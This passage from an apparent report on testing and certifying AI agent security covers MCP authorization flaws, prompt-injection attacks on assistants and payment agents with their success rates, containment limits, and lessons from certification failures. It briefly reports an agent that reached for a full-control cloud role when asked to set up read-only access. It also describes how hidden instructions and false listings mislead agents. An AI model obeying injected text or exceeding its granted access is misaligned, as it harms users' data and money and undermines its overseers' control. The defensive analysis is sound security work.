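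The most common flaw affected 114 of the 119 servers, or 96%. Those 114 are 4.7% of the 2,428 OAuth servers, so the true share among all of them is at least 4.7% but otherwise unknown. Zhou and colleagues suggest that developers choose dynamic registration by default, based in part on the fact that all 1,118 servers advertise it. But the researchers selected those servers because they advertise it. Among all the OAuth servers, 46% did, which is a more informative figure.

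Ordinary OAuth services also have many flaws. Zhou and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the OAuch tool found at least one unaddressed threat at 97 of 100 providers. About 43% of the providers that supported PKCE could be made to skip it. By comparison, 68% of the 119 MCP servers accepted logins with PKCE missing or weakened.

### Nine flaws, sorted by test and by rule

The researchers looked for nine types of flaw. The table's last column is based on both MCP's text and OAuth 2.1, which MCP requires authorization servers to implement.

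| Flaw | Servers | Can a script find it? | What it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone can register any callback address | 114 | Yes | A SHOULD |
| Logins work with PKCE missing or weakened | 81 | Yes | A MUST, if PKCE is missing |
| The consent page hides the callback address | 72 | No, a person has to look | A SHOULD |
| Codes go to a callback the client didn't register | 28 | Yes, with many false alarms | A MUST |
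| The server accepts an identifier nobody registered | 12 | Yes, with many false alarms | A MUST |
| The second hop omits PKCE | 12 | Yes | Outside MCP's text |
| An attacker can change the return address on the second hop | 7 | Yes | A MUST, because the code goes to an unregistered callback |
| A code works twice | 6 | Yes | A MUST |
| The random value that ties a reply to its login is missing or guessable | 3 | Yes | Outside the text, if PKCE works |

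The counts by type add up to 335, ten more than the paper's total. By these counts, 186 flaws (56%) break only a SHOULD. MCP's conformance suite reports a broken SHOULD as a warning, so a server with both of the flaw types concerned could still pass even if the suite tested for them.

The most common flaw accounted for seven of the nine vulnerabilities for which Zhou and colleagues obtained public identifiers. It is hard to forbid because open registration exists to admit clients that are new to the server, and both web-based assistants and attackers have ordinary web addresses as callbacks. Zhou and colleagues recommend that authorization servers accept only callbacks that match an approved list, although makers of new assistants would then have to ask for approval. They also recommend moving to published client documents.

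The OAuth 2.1 draft already requires authorization servers to enforce PKCE for clients that can't keep a long-term secret, including programs on a user's own computer, so a server that issues a token to such a client without PKCE fails a binding rule. Zhou and colleagues instead treat PKCE enforcement as a SHOULD and want MCP to make it a MUST. Accepting PKCE's weak variant, in which the client sends a one-time secret itself instead of its hash, is less clearly a breach, and the paper doesn't count the two cases separately.

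The last flaw in the table matters less than it used to. Clients once relied on a random value, called *state*, to detect forged replies, but PKCE can now do this too, so MCP's text refers to the state value "if used".

Two flaws together can do more harm than either alone. On one server that let assistants edit a company's documents, an attacker could replace the callback address and leave out PKCE. A user who clicked the attacker's link and approved the login would send the authorization code to the attacker, who could then exchange it for a token and take over the account. PKCE would have made the stolen code useless. The researchers tried attacks like this only on their own accounts and stopped before reaching anyone's data.

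A script's findings also need checking by hand. The researchers confirmed 325 of their tool's 379 flags. Most of the 54 false alarms arose because the tool followed at most five redirects, and some servers checked the callback or the client's identifier later than that. Of the 53 flags for unregistered callbacks, 25 were wrong. The tool also needed a real login to analyse, so someone had to sign in to each server first.

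### What the official suite covers

MCP's conformance suite tests clients and servers separately. To test a client, it starts its own MCP server and a fake authorization server, launches the client and records every message. The fake login page approves each request immediately, so the test needs no human input. To test a server, the suite either connects to one that is already running or starts one.

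The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) was the first in which every change to visible behaviour needed a test before it became final. Each such change must include a file that lists every MUST and SHOULD, with either a test or a reason for not testing it. *Conformance Coverage*, from the independent MCP library mcpkit, reproduces these lists as they stood in June 2026. For five of the six authorization changes, the lists contain 12 tested requirements and 15 that are excluded from testing.

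Some exclusions concern things that no message can reveal:

- A client must keep its long-lived tokens confidential, but the suite can't see how the client stores them.
- A desktop client should register as a desktop client, but the suite doesn't know which kind it is testing. It can check only that the client gave a valid answer.
- A client must store its credentials separately for each authorization server. The suite can't inspect the storage, but it can move the client to a new authorization server and check that the old credentials don't turn up there.

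Other exclusions are gaps the maintainers could fill. In June, the suite didn't test a server's own authorization, and it checked only the published settings of authorization servers. A perfect server score at that time was therefore no evidence that the server refused requests without a token.

The checks that pcarleton proposed in January would cover part of this gap, but a server with all nine flaws in the table could still pass them. If a server has a real login page, the suite prints a web address where a person signs in, then continues. Three of the 13 checks concern the server's refusal of a request without a token, and the other ten follow a legitimate login to its end. One check looks at whether the authorization server advertises PKCE, but none tries to log in without it.

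Scripts for the missing cases are not hard to write. The access-control company Pomerium (2026) added such tests to its own software. Some try to redeem an authorization code with a wrong, missing or empty PKCE secret, and others try to use a code twice or from a different client.

Servers and clients also need separate scores, because a developer who reads only a library's server score could miss failures in its client. The MCP PHP SDK's *SDK Tier Target (SEP-1730)* reports an official audit from August 2026 in which the library passed all 67 server tests but only 10 of 50 client tests. The client failed 38 of its 39 scored authorization tests. The library's maintainers had listed all of these failures in advance, so an automated run that used the list would have counted as successful.

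Most of these results concern libraries, and a product built with a good library can still be misconfigured. In a September talk, Carleton (2026), a core MCP maintainer, introduced a hosted version of the tests that developers can run on deployed clients and servers.

### Testing products against each other

A conformance suite checks a product against the specification, while at an interoperability event makers connect their products to see whether they work together. The OpenID Foundation's *Gartner IAM Summit Dec 2026 MCP Security Interoperability Event* describes one with results due between 7 and 9 December 2026. Participants bring MCP clients, servers, gateways, authorization servers or identity providers and test them in groups of two or three. Each company's staff arrange the sessions, run live products and fill in a table about the other companies.

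The event covers three flows. In the first, a client identifies itself with a published document. The second runs from the 401 refusal to a successful request with a token. The third lets companies manage access centrally. A company's identity provider gives the client a signed statement about the employee, and the client exchanges it for a token at another company's authorization server. The employee doesn't have to sign in again for each service, so the company's policy largely replaces the consent page.

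A participant needs only one tick from one partner to succeed. The published results show a feature as working if any partner ticked it, even if it failed with another. In the plan's example, a fictional client, SuperIDE, can't log in to a fictional identity provider, MegaIDP, with a signed token, but MegaIDP's final table still shows the feature as working because other clients succeeded. The organisers intend to publish how many partners each participant tested with, which helps readers judge a tick.

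Nearly all the boxes in the plan record that a valid request worked. It has no row for a token meant for another server or for a login without PKCE. A buyer can use the results to predict whether two products will connect, but needs other tests to check whether they keep attackers out.

### Agents that call other agents or pay

Similar tests are possible for other agent protocols. Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), now hosted by the Linux Foundation, lets agents from different companies give each other tasks. Each agent publishes a "card" that lists its skills and the credentials callers need. A tester can read the card, call the agent without those credentials, and pass it only if it refuses. The A2A project also has its own compatibility tests. Nobody has yet shown whether the nine flaws are as common in A2A, and Zhou and colleagues list A2A and a similar protocol, ANP, as future work.

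Payment protocols add a record of what the user agreed to buy. In the Agent Payments Protocol, which Google introduced in September 2025, the user signs a "mandate" that sets out the purchase or the limits within which the agent may buy. A seller or payment company can check the signature before taking money. Testers can raise the price by a cent after the user has signed, swap the seller, or present a single-purchase mandate a second time, and the payment should fail in each case.

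## Limiting what a correctly authorized agent can be misled into doing

An AI assistant can leak a user's data even when the authorization flow works correctly. Suppose a user gives an assistant access to her files and email and asks it to compare mortgage offers on several websites. One page contains a hidden instruction to email her tax returns to a stranger. If the assistant obeys, it presents a valid token with the right scope to the right server, and every message conforms to the specification.

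The hidden instruction is a prompt injection, which is text that an agent reads and wrongly treats as instructions. manveerc's *The Prompt Injection Problem* describes a real case, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot known as EchoLeak. An attacker could email a user and obtain that user's emails, files and chat messages without the user clicking on anything.

### A program with two masters

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes the same problem in an ordinary program. Customers of Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time, could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in its own directory, so Tymshare gave it permission to write there. The directory also held the company's billing records. When one customer named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output, the compiler overwrote the records.

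Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy because its authority came from two sources, the customer and Tymshare, and it had no way to specify which one it was using for a particular file. Hardy's solution was a capability, a reference that identifies a file and grants permission to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the customer would have to supply another for the debugging output. A customer without access to the billing file could not supply a capability for it.

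An AI agent is harder to repair than the compiler, because a language model receives the user's request and the web page as one body of text, while the compiler's code treated the two files separately. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists separating instructions from data as an open research problem, and adds that separation alone probably wouldn't be enough, because false data can mislead even an agent that follows no outside instructions. Hardy's principle still helps, since the assistant can't send tax returns that it has no permission to open.

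### How often attacks succeed

The best agents now resist most of the attacks in published tests, but results vary widely between models and tasks. VentureBeat and The Decoder report figures from the system cards that Anthropic publishes with its models. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports another test, which the company commissioned from Trajectory Labs. In auto mode, an automated check reviews the agent's actions so that the user doesn't have to.

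| Agent | Test | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, writing code | 200 attempts | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a graphical interface without safeguards | One attempt | 17.8% |
| The same | Up to 200 attempts | 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards |
| Claude Opus 5, using a browser | 129 scenarios | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5, in a test by the security firm Gray Swan | Up to 15 attempts | 2.0% |
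| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, in auto mode | 72 scenarios, 10 attempts each | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with OpenAI's automatic review | The same | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with full access | The same | 19.03% |

The 720 attempts against each model in the Trajectory Labs test came from 72 scenarios. With no failures, the 3/*n* formula therefore gives an upper bound of 4.2% on the share of similar scenarios in which attacks succeed, rather than the 0.4% that 720 independent scenarios would give. Trajectory Labs had tuned the attacks against an older Claude model, so the test is also weak evidence about attackers who adapt to the current one. OpenAI updated its automatic review before Anthropic published the results. Willison (2026) has since drawn attention to a piece titled "Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode".

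On average, only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the newest Claude models in the Trajectory Labs test, even without auto mode or other safeguards. Cheaper models can be much more vulnerable. In *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) tested shopping agents built on the small Gemini models that the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses in its samples. The attacker was a seller who controlled only the text of a product listing.

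| What the listing led the agent to do | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Fetch another customer's payment details | 90% |
| Fill the cart with something other than what the user saw | 56% |
| Choose a dearer product because of a false claim, for example about stock | 73.3% |

The false claim contains no instruction, so training a model to ignore instructions in web pages doesn't help. The claim worked at least some of the time on all 17 Google models tested. Of two models from other companies, it misled one only 1.2% of the time, so models can learn to resist it. But a buyer can't tell from a model's price or maker whether the model will resist.

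### Limits that still hold when an agent is misled

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can yet prevent prompt injection, and it requires implementers to treat every agent as a potential attacker. On this view, the practical aim is to limit what a misled agent can do. A component outside the model can enforce most of these limits, so a tester can check them without first fooling the agent.

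| Limit | Pass-or-fail test | Harm it caps | Cost in usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow scope | Request a file outside the permitted folder | The data within reach | The agent gets stuck when a task needs another folder |
| Short-lived token | Use the token just after it expires | How long an attack can last | Long tasks need renewed access |
| Spending limit | Send two payments at once that together exceed it | Money lost | Large purchases wait for the user |
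| Rate limit | Send one request too many | Damage done before someone notices | Large jobs take longer |
| Confirmation | Try to delete a file without the user's approval | Irreversible actions, if the user reads the prompt | Interruptions |
| Signed payment mandate | Pay a seller that the mandate doesn't list | What the agent can buy, and from whom | The user has to set the conditions in advance |
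| Separation of untrusted text | Try to email a private file to an address taken from a web page | Actions that outside text can cause | Some tasks fail |

Narrow scopes also limit the damage from an agent's own mistakes. Anthropic reports that when an employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, it tried to use a role with full control of the company's cloud account. Auto mode's automated check blocked the attempt. A token that couldn't assign such a role would have stopped it even if the check had not.

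Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes running an agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment, as safe but laborious to maintain, because someone has to configure each new capability. An agent can instead receive only the tools that its current task needs. In *AgentDojo* (2024), a set of simulated office and banking tasks with planted attacks, limiting tools this way cut attackers' success rate to 7.5%. The defense may fail when one session covers several tasks, because an injected instruction can stay in the agent's context until a later task supplies the tool the attack needs. A requirement to limit tools by task should therefore also require the agent to start each task with a clean context.

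Short-lived tokens protect less against prompt injection than against theft, because a misled agent can copy a folder in seconds, before its token expires. Once the token does expire, a thief can't use it, and an agent following an injected instruction left in an old session no longer has access. An OWASP researcher quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* recommends short-lived credentials for containing agents, alongside monitoring that can stop an attack in progress.

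### What a payment mandate limits

A user who won't be present for a purchase can sign an AP2 mandate with conditions on the seller, the items, the amount, the timing and the total budget. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires ordinary code, not a language model, to check these conditions. A verifier that doesn't recognise a condition must treat it as failed.

Even a simple limit like "50 dollars a day" needs careful translation, because AP2 has no condition for it. A user can combine a maximum of 50 dollars per payment with a daily frequency, but the agent can then make only one purchase a day. Allowing five 10-dollar purchases in a day would require either a new kind of condition or a new mandate each day with a 50-dollar budget.

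The units need testing too. AP2 defines the maximum per payment in cents, but one of its examples gives the maximum as 100.50, which looks like dollars. A verifier that read 5,000 cents as 5,000 dollars would allow payments a hundred times too large. A tester can catch this by setting the maximum to 5,000 cents and checking that the verifier rejects a payment of 50.01 dollars.

A mandate can also be valid without limiting anything. Louck and colleagues found that AP2's sample agent for purchases made with the user present leaves the list of conditions empty, and the verification code finds no violation in an empty list. In that mode, the user's approval of the cart is the main protection. A buyer who wants firmer limits should require a test that the system rejects any mandate without a maximum amount and a list of sellers.

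Even a full set of conditions, like any spending limit, can't ensure that the agent buys the right thing. In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) identified 48 threats to AP2 and rated eight of them high-risk in at least one type of deployment. They conclude that valid signatures alone don't ensure that a purchase reflects the user's intent if someone manipulated what the agent saw beforehand. They built their own test system because no complete public one existed, so their work can't show how often such attacks happen in practice.

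Louck and colleagues propose additional checks, including one that compares the cart with the listing the agent displayed and another that stops the agent from choosing whose payment details to fetch. These checks blocked the first two attacks without false alarms. In the third, the agent picks the more expensive of two suitable products when the user has set no budget. The system can do no more than ask the user to confirm the choice, which means an extra question for people who wanted the better product.

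The card standards body EMVCo is developing a way for those who handle a payment to see what the consumer authorized an AI agent to do, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). A bank could then compare a disputed purchase with the original permission.

### Keeping outside text away from the plan

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL, a 2025 system that limits what outside text can change. One language model sees only the user's request and writes a plan, much like a short computer program. A second model reads outside material but has no tools. An ordinary program then carries out the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from and checks a set of rules before every tool call.

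In the mortgage example, the plan would be to open the websites, extract the interest rates and put them in a table. A hidden instruction to email the tax returns has no effect because the plan contains no step that sends email. If the user had also asked the assistant to write to her broker, a rule could require the recipient's address to come from her and not from a web page. This protection depends on correct rules and a program that enforces them correctly, but it doesn't require either model to recognise the attack.

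CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo. Its designers reported that it completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an agent without the defence. Louck and colleagues also put the loss at several percentage points. A score on a fixed set of tasks doesn't measure the work of writing the rules that each tool needs.

The guarantee covers how data moves but does not ensure that the data is true. A website that advertises a false interest rate can still get its offer to the top of the table, because the user asked for rates from that website. Requests such as "do whatever my accountant's email asks" are also a poor fit, because the plan then has to come from outside text.

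Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", which Glama (2025) reproduces, is a simpler restriction. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of three properties: processing untrustworthy inputs, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to change things or communicate externally. The mortgage assistant has all three. Its user could remove one by comparing offers in a session without access to her files. A tester can check a session's settings against the rule, but the OWASP researcher points out that some attacks work with only two of the properties. manveerc explains that Meta requires a person to supervise the agent when a task needs all three.

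### What a permission prompt proves

Human supervision is usually an approval prompt. A tester can confirm that the prompt appears and that the agent does nothing until someone clicks "approve", but not that the person read the prompt or made a decision.

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts. An earlier Anthropic figure was 93%. Most requests are probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. If one request in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%.

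Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Testers rejected about 17% of these commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users, and Anthropic was making the case for its own product. But low stakes alone don't easily explain why attention fell during a session, since the stakes stayed the same throughout. Auto mode's 89% is a measured rate, not a guarantee, and auto mode let 116 of the dangerous commands through.

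People pay more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval. A company could ask users to approve one plan instead of 50 commands, as long as the agent can't depart from the plan after reading a hostile web page. Too many prompts also lead people to turn them off. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer.

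These figures concern programmers and individual commands, so they don't measure whether people understand the scopes on a consent page. Someone who approves "manage your files" may not realise that it includes deleting them. A company can find out by asking new users, just after they approve, whether the assistant can now delete a file. It can measure attention by occasionally showing users a harmless imitation of a dangerous request and counting how many reject it.

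AP2 addresses a different weakness in consent. It requires that the screen where the user approves a mandate not rely on a language model, so a misled agent can't reword what the user sees. A tester can compare the screen with the mandate the user signs. *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout* (Sataua, 2026) reports that many shoppers remain wary of giving agents the final say, so they seem to want such a screen.

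### The worst loss under two tokens

Suppose a web page misleads the mortgage assistant, and the user notices seven days later. She has 30,000 files in her account and 6,000 dollars of credit on her card. With a broad token, the assistant can read, delete and email any file and charge the card. With a narrow token, it can only read the 40 files in her mortgage folder and spend up to 50 dollars a day on fees and property reports.

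| Worst case | Broad token | Narrow token |
|---|---|---|
| Files copied | 30,000 | 40 |
| Files deleted | 30,000 | None |
| Money spent on the first day | $6,000 | $50 |
| Money spent in seven days | $6,000 | $350 |

The limits in the right-hand column hold no matter how often web pages mislead the assistant, as long as it has no other route to the files or the card. The tester should look for ways around the limits. A shortcut inside the mortgage folder might lead to a file elsewhere, and two 30-dollar payments sent at once might both pass if the payment service adds them up too late. If the limit resets at midnight, the assistant can also spend 100 dollars within two minutes, half just before midnight and half just after.

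A rate limit would help most with the broad token. At 100 files an hour, copying the whole account would take twelve and a half days, and a user who noticed after one day would lose 2,400 files instead of 30,000. With the narrow token, the same limit would make no difference, because the assistant could copy all 40 files in the first hour.

Lenders often ask for tax returns, so the mortgage folder may contain the files the attacker wants. Neither the narrow scope nor the spending limit protects them. The user would also need a rule that the assistant can send files only to addresses she has approved. A tester can check this rule by trying to send a file to any other address.

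## Running a certification scheme so that a certificate means something

A company that buys an AI agent will rarely test the agent's log, tokens and spending limits itself, and will probably look for a certificate instead. The certificate helps only if someone competent tested the right parts and the result still holds for the version the company installs. Certification schemes for AI interfaces are too new to have much of a track record, but two computer security schemes have certified products for decades, and researchers have documented how some of those products failed.

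### Common Criteria and FIPS 140

Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of hardware and software. The maker writes a security target, which specifies the part of the product to evaluate, its security functions and the checks the evaluator should make. A laboratory does the evaluation and a national authority issues the certificate. The cost is hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, according to *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023). The certificate's assurance level runs from 1 to 7. *A Quantitative Analysis of Common Criteria Certification Practice* (Kaluvuri, Bezzi and Roudier) points out that this level measures how thorough the evaluation was, not whether the product is secure.

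FIPS 140 is a US government standard for cryptographic modules, the parts of a product that encrypt data and handle keys. Federal agencies that need encryption must buy validated modules. NIST, the US standards institute, runs the programme with a Canadian agency, and NIST-accredited laboratories do the testing. The maker must also publish a security policy that describes how the module creates and stores its keys. The failures below happened under version 140-2, which dates from 2001.

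### USB drives with a flaw outside the certified part

In December 2009, the German security firm SySS reported that it could open encrypted USB drives from Kingston, SanDisk and Verbatim without the password. At least three of the models had FIPS 140-2 certificates, according to Route Fifty's *FIPS-certified USB drives have security flaws*. The drives used strong encryption, but a program on the user's computer checked the password. If the password was right, the program sent the drive an unlocking message, which was the same for every password and every drive of that type. SySS wrote a tool that made the program send this message whatever the user typed.

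NIST's first analysis attributed the flaw to the program on the computer, not the module it had certified, and the certificates initially stayed in force. Schneier on Security's *FIPS 140-2 Level 2 Certified USB Memory Stick Cracked* (2010) explains that a Level 2 certificate meant only that the product used good algorithms and had some protection against tampering. Buyers took it to mean the drive was secure. A tester could probably have found the flaw by unlocking two drives with different passwords and comparing the messages, but the program was outside the certified part.

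Kingston recalled several ranges of drives. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cracked USB drives show NIST certification is not so secure* reports that Verbatim and SanDisk issued new software, and that Verbatim stressed its hardware was not at fault. Makers can still exclude software that comes with a drive from certification. Kingston's security policy for a later model, the IronKey S1000, excludes the files on a read-only part of the drive on the grounds that they can't compromise the module. A tester can check such a claim by replacing the excluded software with a hostile version and trying to open the drive.

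### A random-number generator that the standard allowed

Encryption keys have to be unpredictable, so a module needs a good source of random numbers. For years, FIPS 140 allowed a generator called ANSI X9.31, which encrypts the current time *T* with a fixed key *K*, combines the result bit by bit (⊕) with a secret state *V*, and encrypts again with *K*. The output is *R* = E(E(*T*) ⊕ *V*), where E means encryption with *K*. The generator then computes a new *V* for the next output.

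Anyone who knows *K* can reverse the calculation. Decrypting *R* gives E(*T*) ⊕ *V*, and XORing that with E(*T*) leaves *V*. The attacker only has to guess the time, *T*. If the clock counts microseconds and the attacker knows the time to within a second, there are a million possibilities, which the attacker can test against another output to find the right one. The attacker can then predict the generator's next keys.

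Researchers pointed out in 1998 that *K* must stay secret, but NIST's description of the generator didn't specify how to create it. A maker could therefore build the same key into every copy of a product and still conform. Cohney, Green and Heninger (2018), in *Practical state recovery attacks against legacy RNG implementations*, read the security policies of 288 vendors with certificates for this generator:

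| What the vendor's security policy says about the key | Vendors |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 127 |
| The product or user creates it in a way the researchers considered safe | 149 |
| It is fixed in the product | 12 |

Twelve vendors had described a likely weakness in public documents, and their products had still passed. The researchers could obtain only one of these products, Fortinet's FortiOS 4. Its policy stated that the key came from outside the module, but every copy they examined contained the sample key from NIST's own test suite. They could work out the generator's state in under a second, and found more than 25,000 vulnerable machines on the internet. The other eleven cases are less certain, because some vendors may have given each device its own key, and one told the researchers that its fixed key was only for self-tests.

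A test of the generator's output could not have found the flaw, because the output looks random to anyone who doesn't know the key *K*. The laboratories would have had to check where the key came from, and the standard would have had to forbid a shared one. According to Threatpost's *DUHK Attack Exposes Gaps in FIPS Certification*, NIST approved the generator until January 2016, 18 years after the warning. The generator accounted for 47% of the certificates for random-number generators issued between 2008 and 2016, although NIST had published newer designs in 2006.

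### A chip flaw that spread through other products

An RSA public key, a common kind of encryption key, contains the product of two large prime numbers, and the key is secure only if nobody can work out the primes. Infineon, a German chip maker, used a fast method that produced only a small fraction of the possible primes. *ROCA* (Nemec, Sys and colleagues, 2017) showed that an attacker could calculate the private key from the public one, for up to $80 for a 1,024-bit key and $40,000 for a 2,048-bit key. Devices with FIPS 140-2 and high-level Common Criteria certificates had contained the flaw since at least 2012.

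A laboratory could have found this flaw from the output alone. Dividing an ordinary RSA public key by 11 can leave any of ten remainders, but Infineon's keys left only 1 or 10. Dividing by 37 can leave any of 36 remainders, but Infineon's keys left only three. An ordinary key fits both patterns about once in 60 times, so five ordinary keys in a row would all fit less than once in 700 million. Nemec and colleagues discovered the problem by studying the statistics of keys from many chip cards, without taking a chip apart.

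The laboratories would have had to know which pattern to look for, and outside mathematicians seem never to have had a chance to review Infineon's method. *Reconstructing ROCA* (Bernstein and Lange, 2017) quotes the discoverers' complaint that Common Criteria evaluations award extra points when a design is hard for attackers to obtain. Infineon replied that nobody had known of any mathematical weakness and that certification had found none. In a talk on the flaw, Ansper (2017) said more generally that certification doesn't establish that a product is secure against known and unknown threats.

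The chips were inside laptops, security keys, passports and identity cards, many of which had certificates of their own. The Estonian Information System Authority's *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018) puts the total at a billion chips or more, including those in 800,000 Estonian identity cards. The researchers who found the flaw told Infineon in February 2017. In June, an Austrian report to EU governments named two affected products, but Estonia's cards had a different certified chip with the same faulty software, so the report didn't alert the Estonian government. The government learned of the flaw from the researchers in late summer, shortly before an election in which people could vote online with the cards.

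Estonia suspended the certificates on 760,000 cards in November. Owners could update their cards from home, and about 330,000 cards had new software a month later, according to the authority's *Estonia resolves its ID-card crisis* (2017). The updates worked because the cards contained other cryptographic software that the flaw didn't affect.

### An audit that didn't keep an intruder out

DigiNotar, a Dutch company, issued certificates that browsers use to recognise websites, and certificates for legally binding signatures. The accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers had certified that DigiNotar's management system for issuing certificates complied with two European standards. In 2011, an intruder broke into the company's network and issued false certificates, including one for Google. The Dutch regulator then found that DigiNotar was violating one of these standards on many points, according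 to SANS Internet Storm Center's *DigiNotar looses their accreditation for qualified certificates*.

The auditor may have missed the violations, or the violations may have begun after the audit. In either case, a browser maker who relied on the certificate couldn't have known about them. An audit of a management system mainly examines procedures and records, so certifiers who need evidence about intruders should also hire a team to try to break in.

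DigiNotar also had trouble revoking the false certificates, because it had no complete record of what the intruder had issued. On 1 September, the server that reports whether certificates are valid began to reject every certificate that DigiNotar had no record of issuing. This in effect revoked all the remaining false ones, according to Fox-IT, the security company that investigated the break-in. A certification scheme can do the same by publishing a complete list of valid certificates, so that a forged one fails the check even if nobody has reported it.

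### Matching certificates to known vulnerabilities

Four failures can't show how certified products do in general. Janovsky and colleagues collected the records of 5,356 Common Criteria certificates, of which 1,631 were active, and used a program to match them with affected products listed in the US National Vulnerability Database. The program looked for the same maker, a matching version number and a similar product name. Two of the researchers checked its matches for 100 certificates and found that 89% were right.

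The program found at least one known vulnerability for 362 certificates, or about 7%. The true share is probably higher, since some flaws never enter the database. Makers of chip cards rarely report flaws there, so the researchers left these cards out of the rest of the analysis. They then tested whether products that met stricter requirements had fewer or milder vulnerabilities while their certificates were valid. In the table, −1 means that stricter requirements always went with lower figures, and 0 means no relationship.

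| Requirement | Correlation with number of vulnerabilities | Correlation with average severity |
|---|---|---|
| Control over versions and changes | −0.08 | −0.35 |
| Range of items under that control | −0.07 | −0.35 |
| Search for vulnerabilities by the evaluator | −0.08 | −0.34 |
| Share of functions that the maker tested | −0.03, not significant | −0.33 |
| Independent testing | −0.05 | −0.29 |
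| Detail of the functional specification | −0.06 | −0.24 |
| Overall assurance level | −0.02, not significant | −0.28 |
| Procedures for fixing reported flaws | +0.06 | +0.14 |

Stricter requirements were associated with noticeably milder vulnerabilities, but almost as many of them. Even the strongest correlation, −0.35, is moderate. Squaring it gives 0.12, so the requirement accounts for only about 12% of the variation in the severity rankings.

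The stricter requirements may not have caused the difference. Makers choose their own assurance level, and those who choose a high one may write better software anyway or sell simpler products. A higher level also raises most of the requirements together, so we can't tell from the data which ones matter. Many certificates cover successive versions of the same product, so there are fewer independent cases than certificates.

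The researchers tested only for negative correlations and reported no positive ones. But their figures for the last row of the table imply that a test for positive correlations would have shown significantly more vulnerabilities, at the same 1% threshold, in products with stricter procedures for fixing flaws. The makers of these products may be better at receiving and publishing reports. If so, a scheme that ranked products by their number of published flaws would penalise the most open makers.

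### Chip cards and Cyber Essentials

Payment cards are a more encouraging example. A magnetic stripe holds the same data for every purchase, so a thief who copies it has a working card. A chip contains a secret key and computes a new code for each purchase. Card companies require cards and terminals to pass tests based on a common specification. From October 2015, the US card networks also required the shop or the bank, whichever had not adopted chips, to pay for counterfeit fraud. Visa reported that losses from counterfeit cards at US shops that had switched to chips were 87% lower in March 2019 than in September 2015.

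This figure combines the effects of testing, the chip and the new rule on who pays. It also leaves out online purchases, where a thief needs only the card number and where much of the fraud moved. But it shows that a narrow, testable requirement can greatly reduce the harm it was written to prevent.

Cyber Essentials, a British government scheme, covers five basic protections: firewalls, secure settings, prompt updates, control of user accounts and defence against malicious software. At the basic level, an assessor reviews a company's answers to a questionnaire. At the higher level, the assessor also tests the company's systems. Certificates last a year. According to the government, organisations with these protections make 92% fewer insurance claims.

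Careful companies are more likely to apply, so the scheme can't explain the whole difference in claims. If careful companies would make half as many claims as others even without the scheme, certified companies would still make 84% fewer claims than careful companies without it. The scheme would have little effect only if nearly all the difference came from which companies apply.

### Who applies and who pays the tester

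A certificate that is easy to get can attract the wrong applicants. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2009), Benjamin Edelman compared websites that had a TRUSTe privacy seal with websites that didn't. Using safety ratings based on automated tests, he classed 5.4% of the certified sites as untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the others. A seal helps a site that sends spam more than an honest shop with a good reputation, because it brings the spam site customers who would otherwise stay away. A competing seal with somewhat stricter requirements didn't have this problem.

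Makers of AI agents face the same incentives. If a scheme certifies logs by reviewing the maker's own documents, as C2PA's programme at first did for content credentials, a maker with a poor log can get the same certificate as one with a good log, and has more to gain from it. Testing the product makes it harder for makers with poor logs to get certified.

Makers usually choose and pay the laboratory that tests their product, so a laboratory that fails too many products may lose customers. NIST mentioned this conflict of interest to Cohney and colleagues, along with the skill and workload of laboratory staff. A scheme can instead collect the fees from makers, assign each product to a laboratory, and pay the laboratory the same amount for a pass or a fail.

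The scheme can also check the laboratories by sending them products with deliberate faults. For example, it could submit an agent that randomly leaves one in 50 tool calls out of its log. A laboratory that makes 300 calls and compares the log with the tool's own records has only a 0.2% chance of missing the fault. A laboratory that passes the agent almost certainly didn't do the comparison.

### A certificate for a hiring agent

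Suppose a scheme certifies the job-screening agent, which reaches the applicant database through an MCP server while a separate program logs every call. The certificate might contain these lines:

| Line | Text |
|---|---|
| Claim | The log records every change the agent makes to the database, and the server refuses requests without a valid token |
| Tested parts | Logging program 2.1, MCP server 5.0 and every route from the agent to the database |
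| Left out | The language model and the quality of its decisions |
| Rules | The scheme's list of log fields, and MCP's authorization rules of 28 July 2026 |
| Method | 300 tool calls, attacks by a hostile agent, and a review of the source code |
| Components | Every software library, with its version |
| Validity | One year, with tests for each new version |
| Status | Valid, suspended or withdrawn, as shown on the scheme's website |

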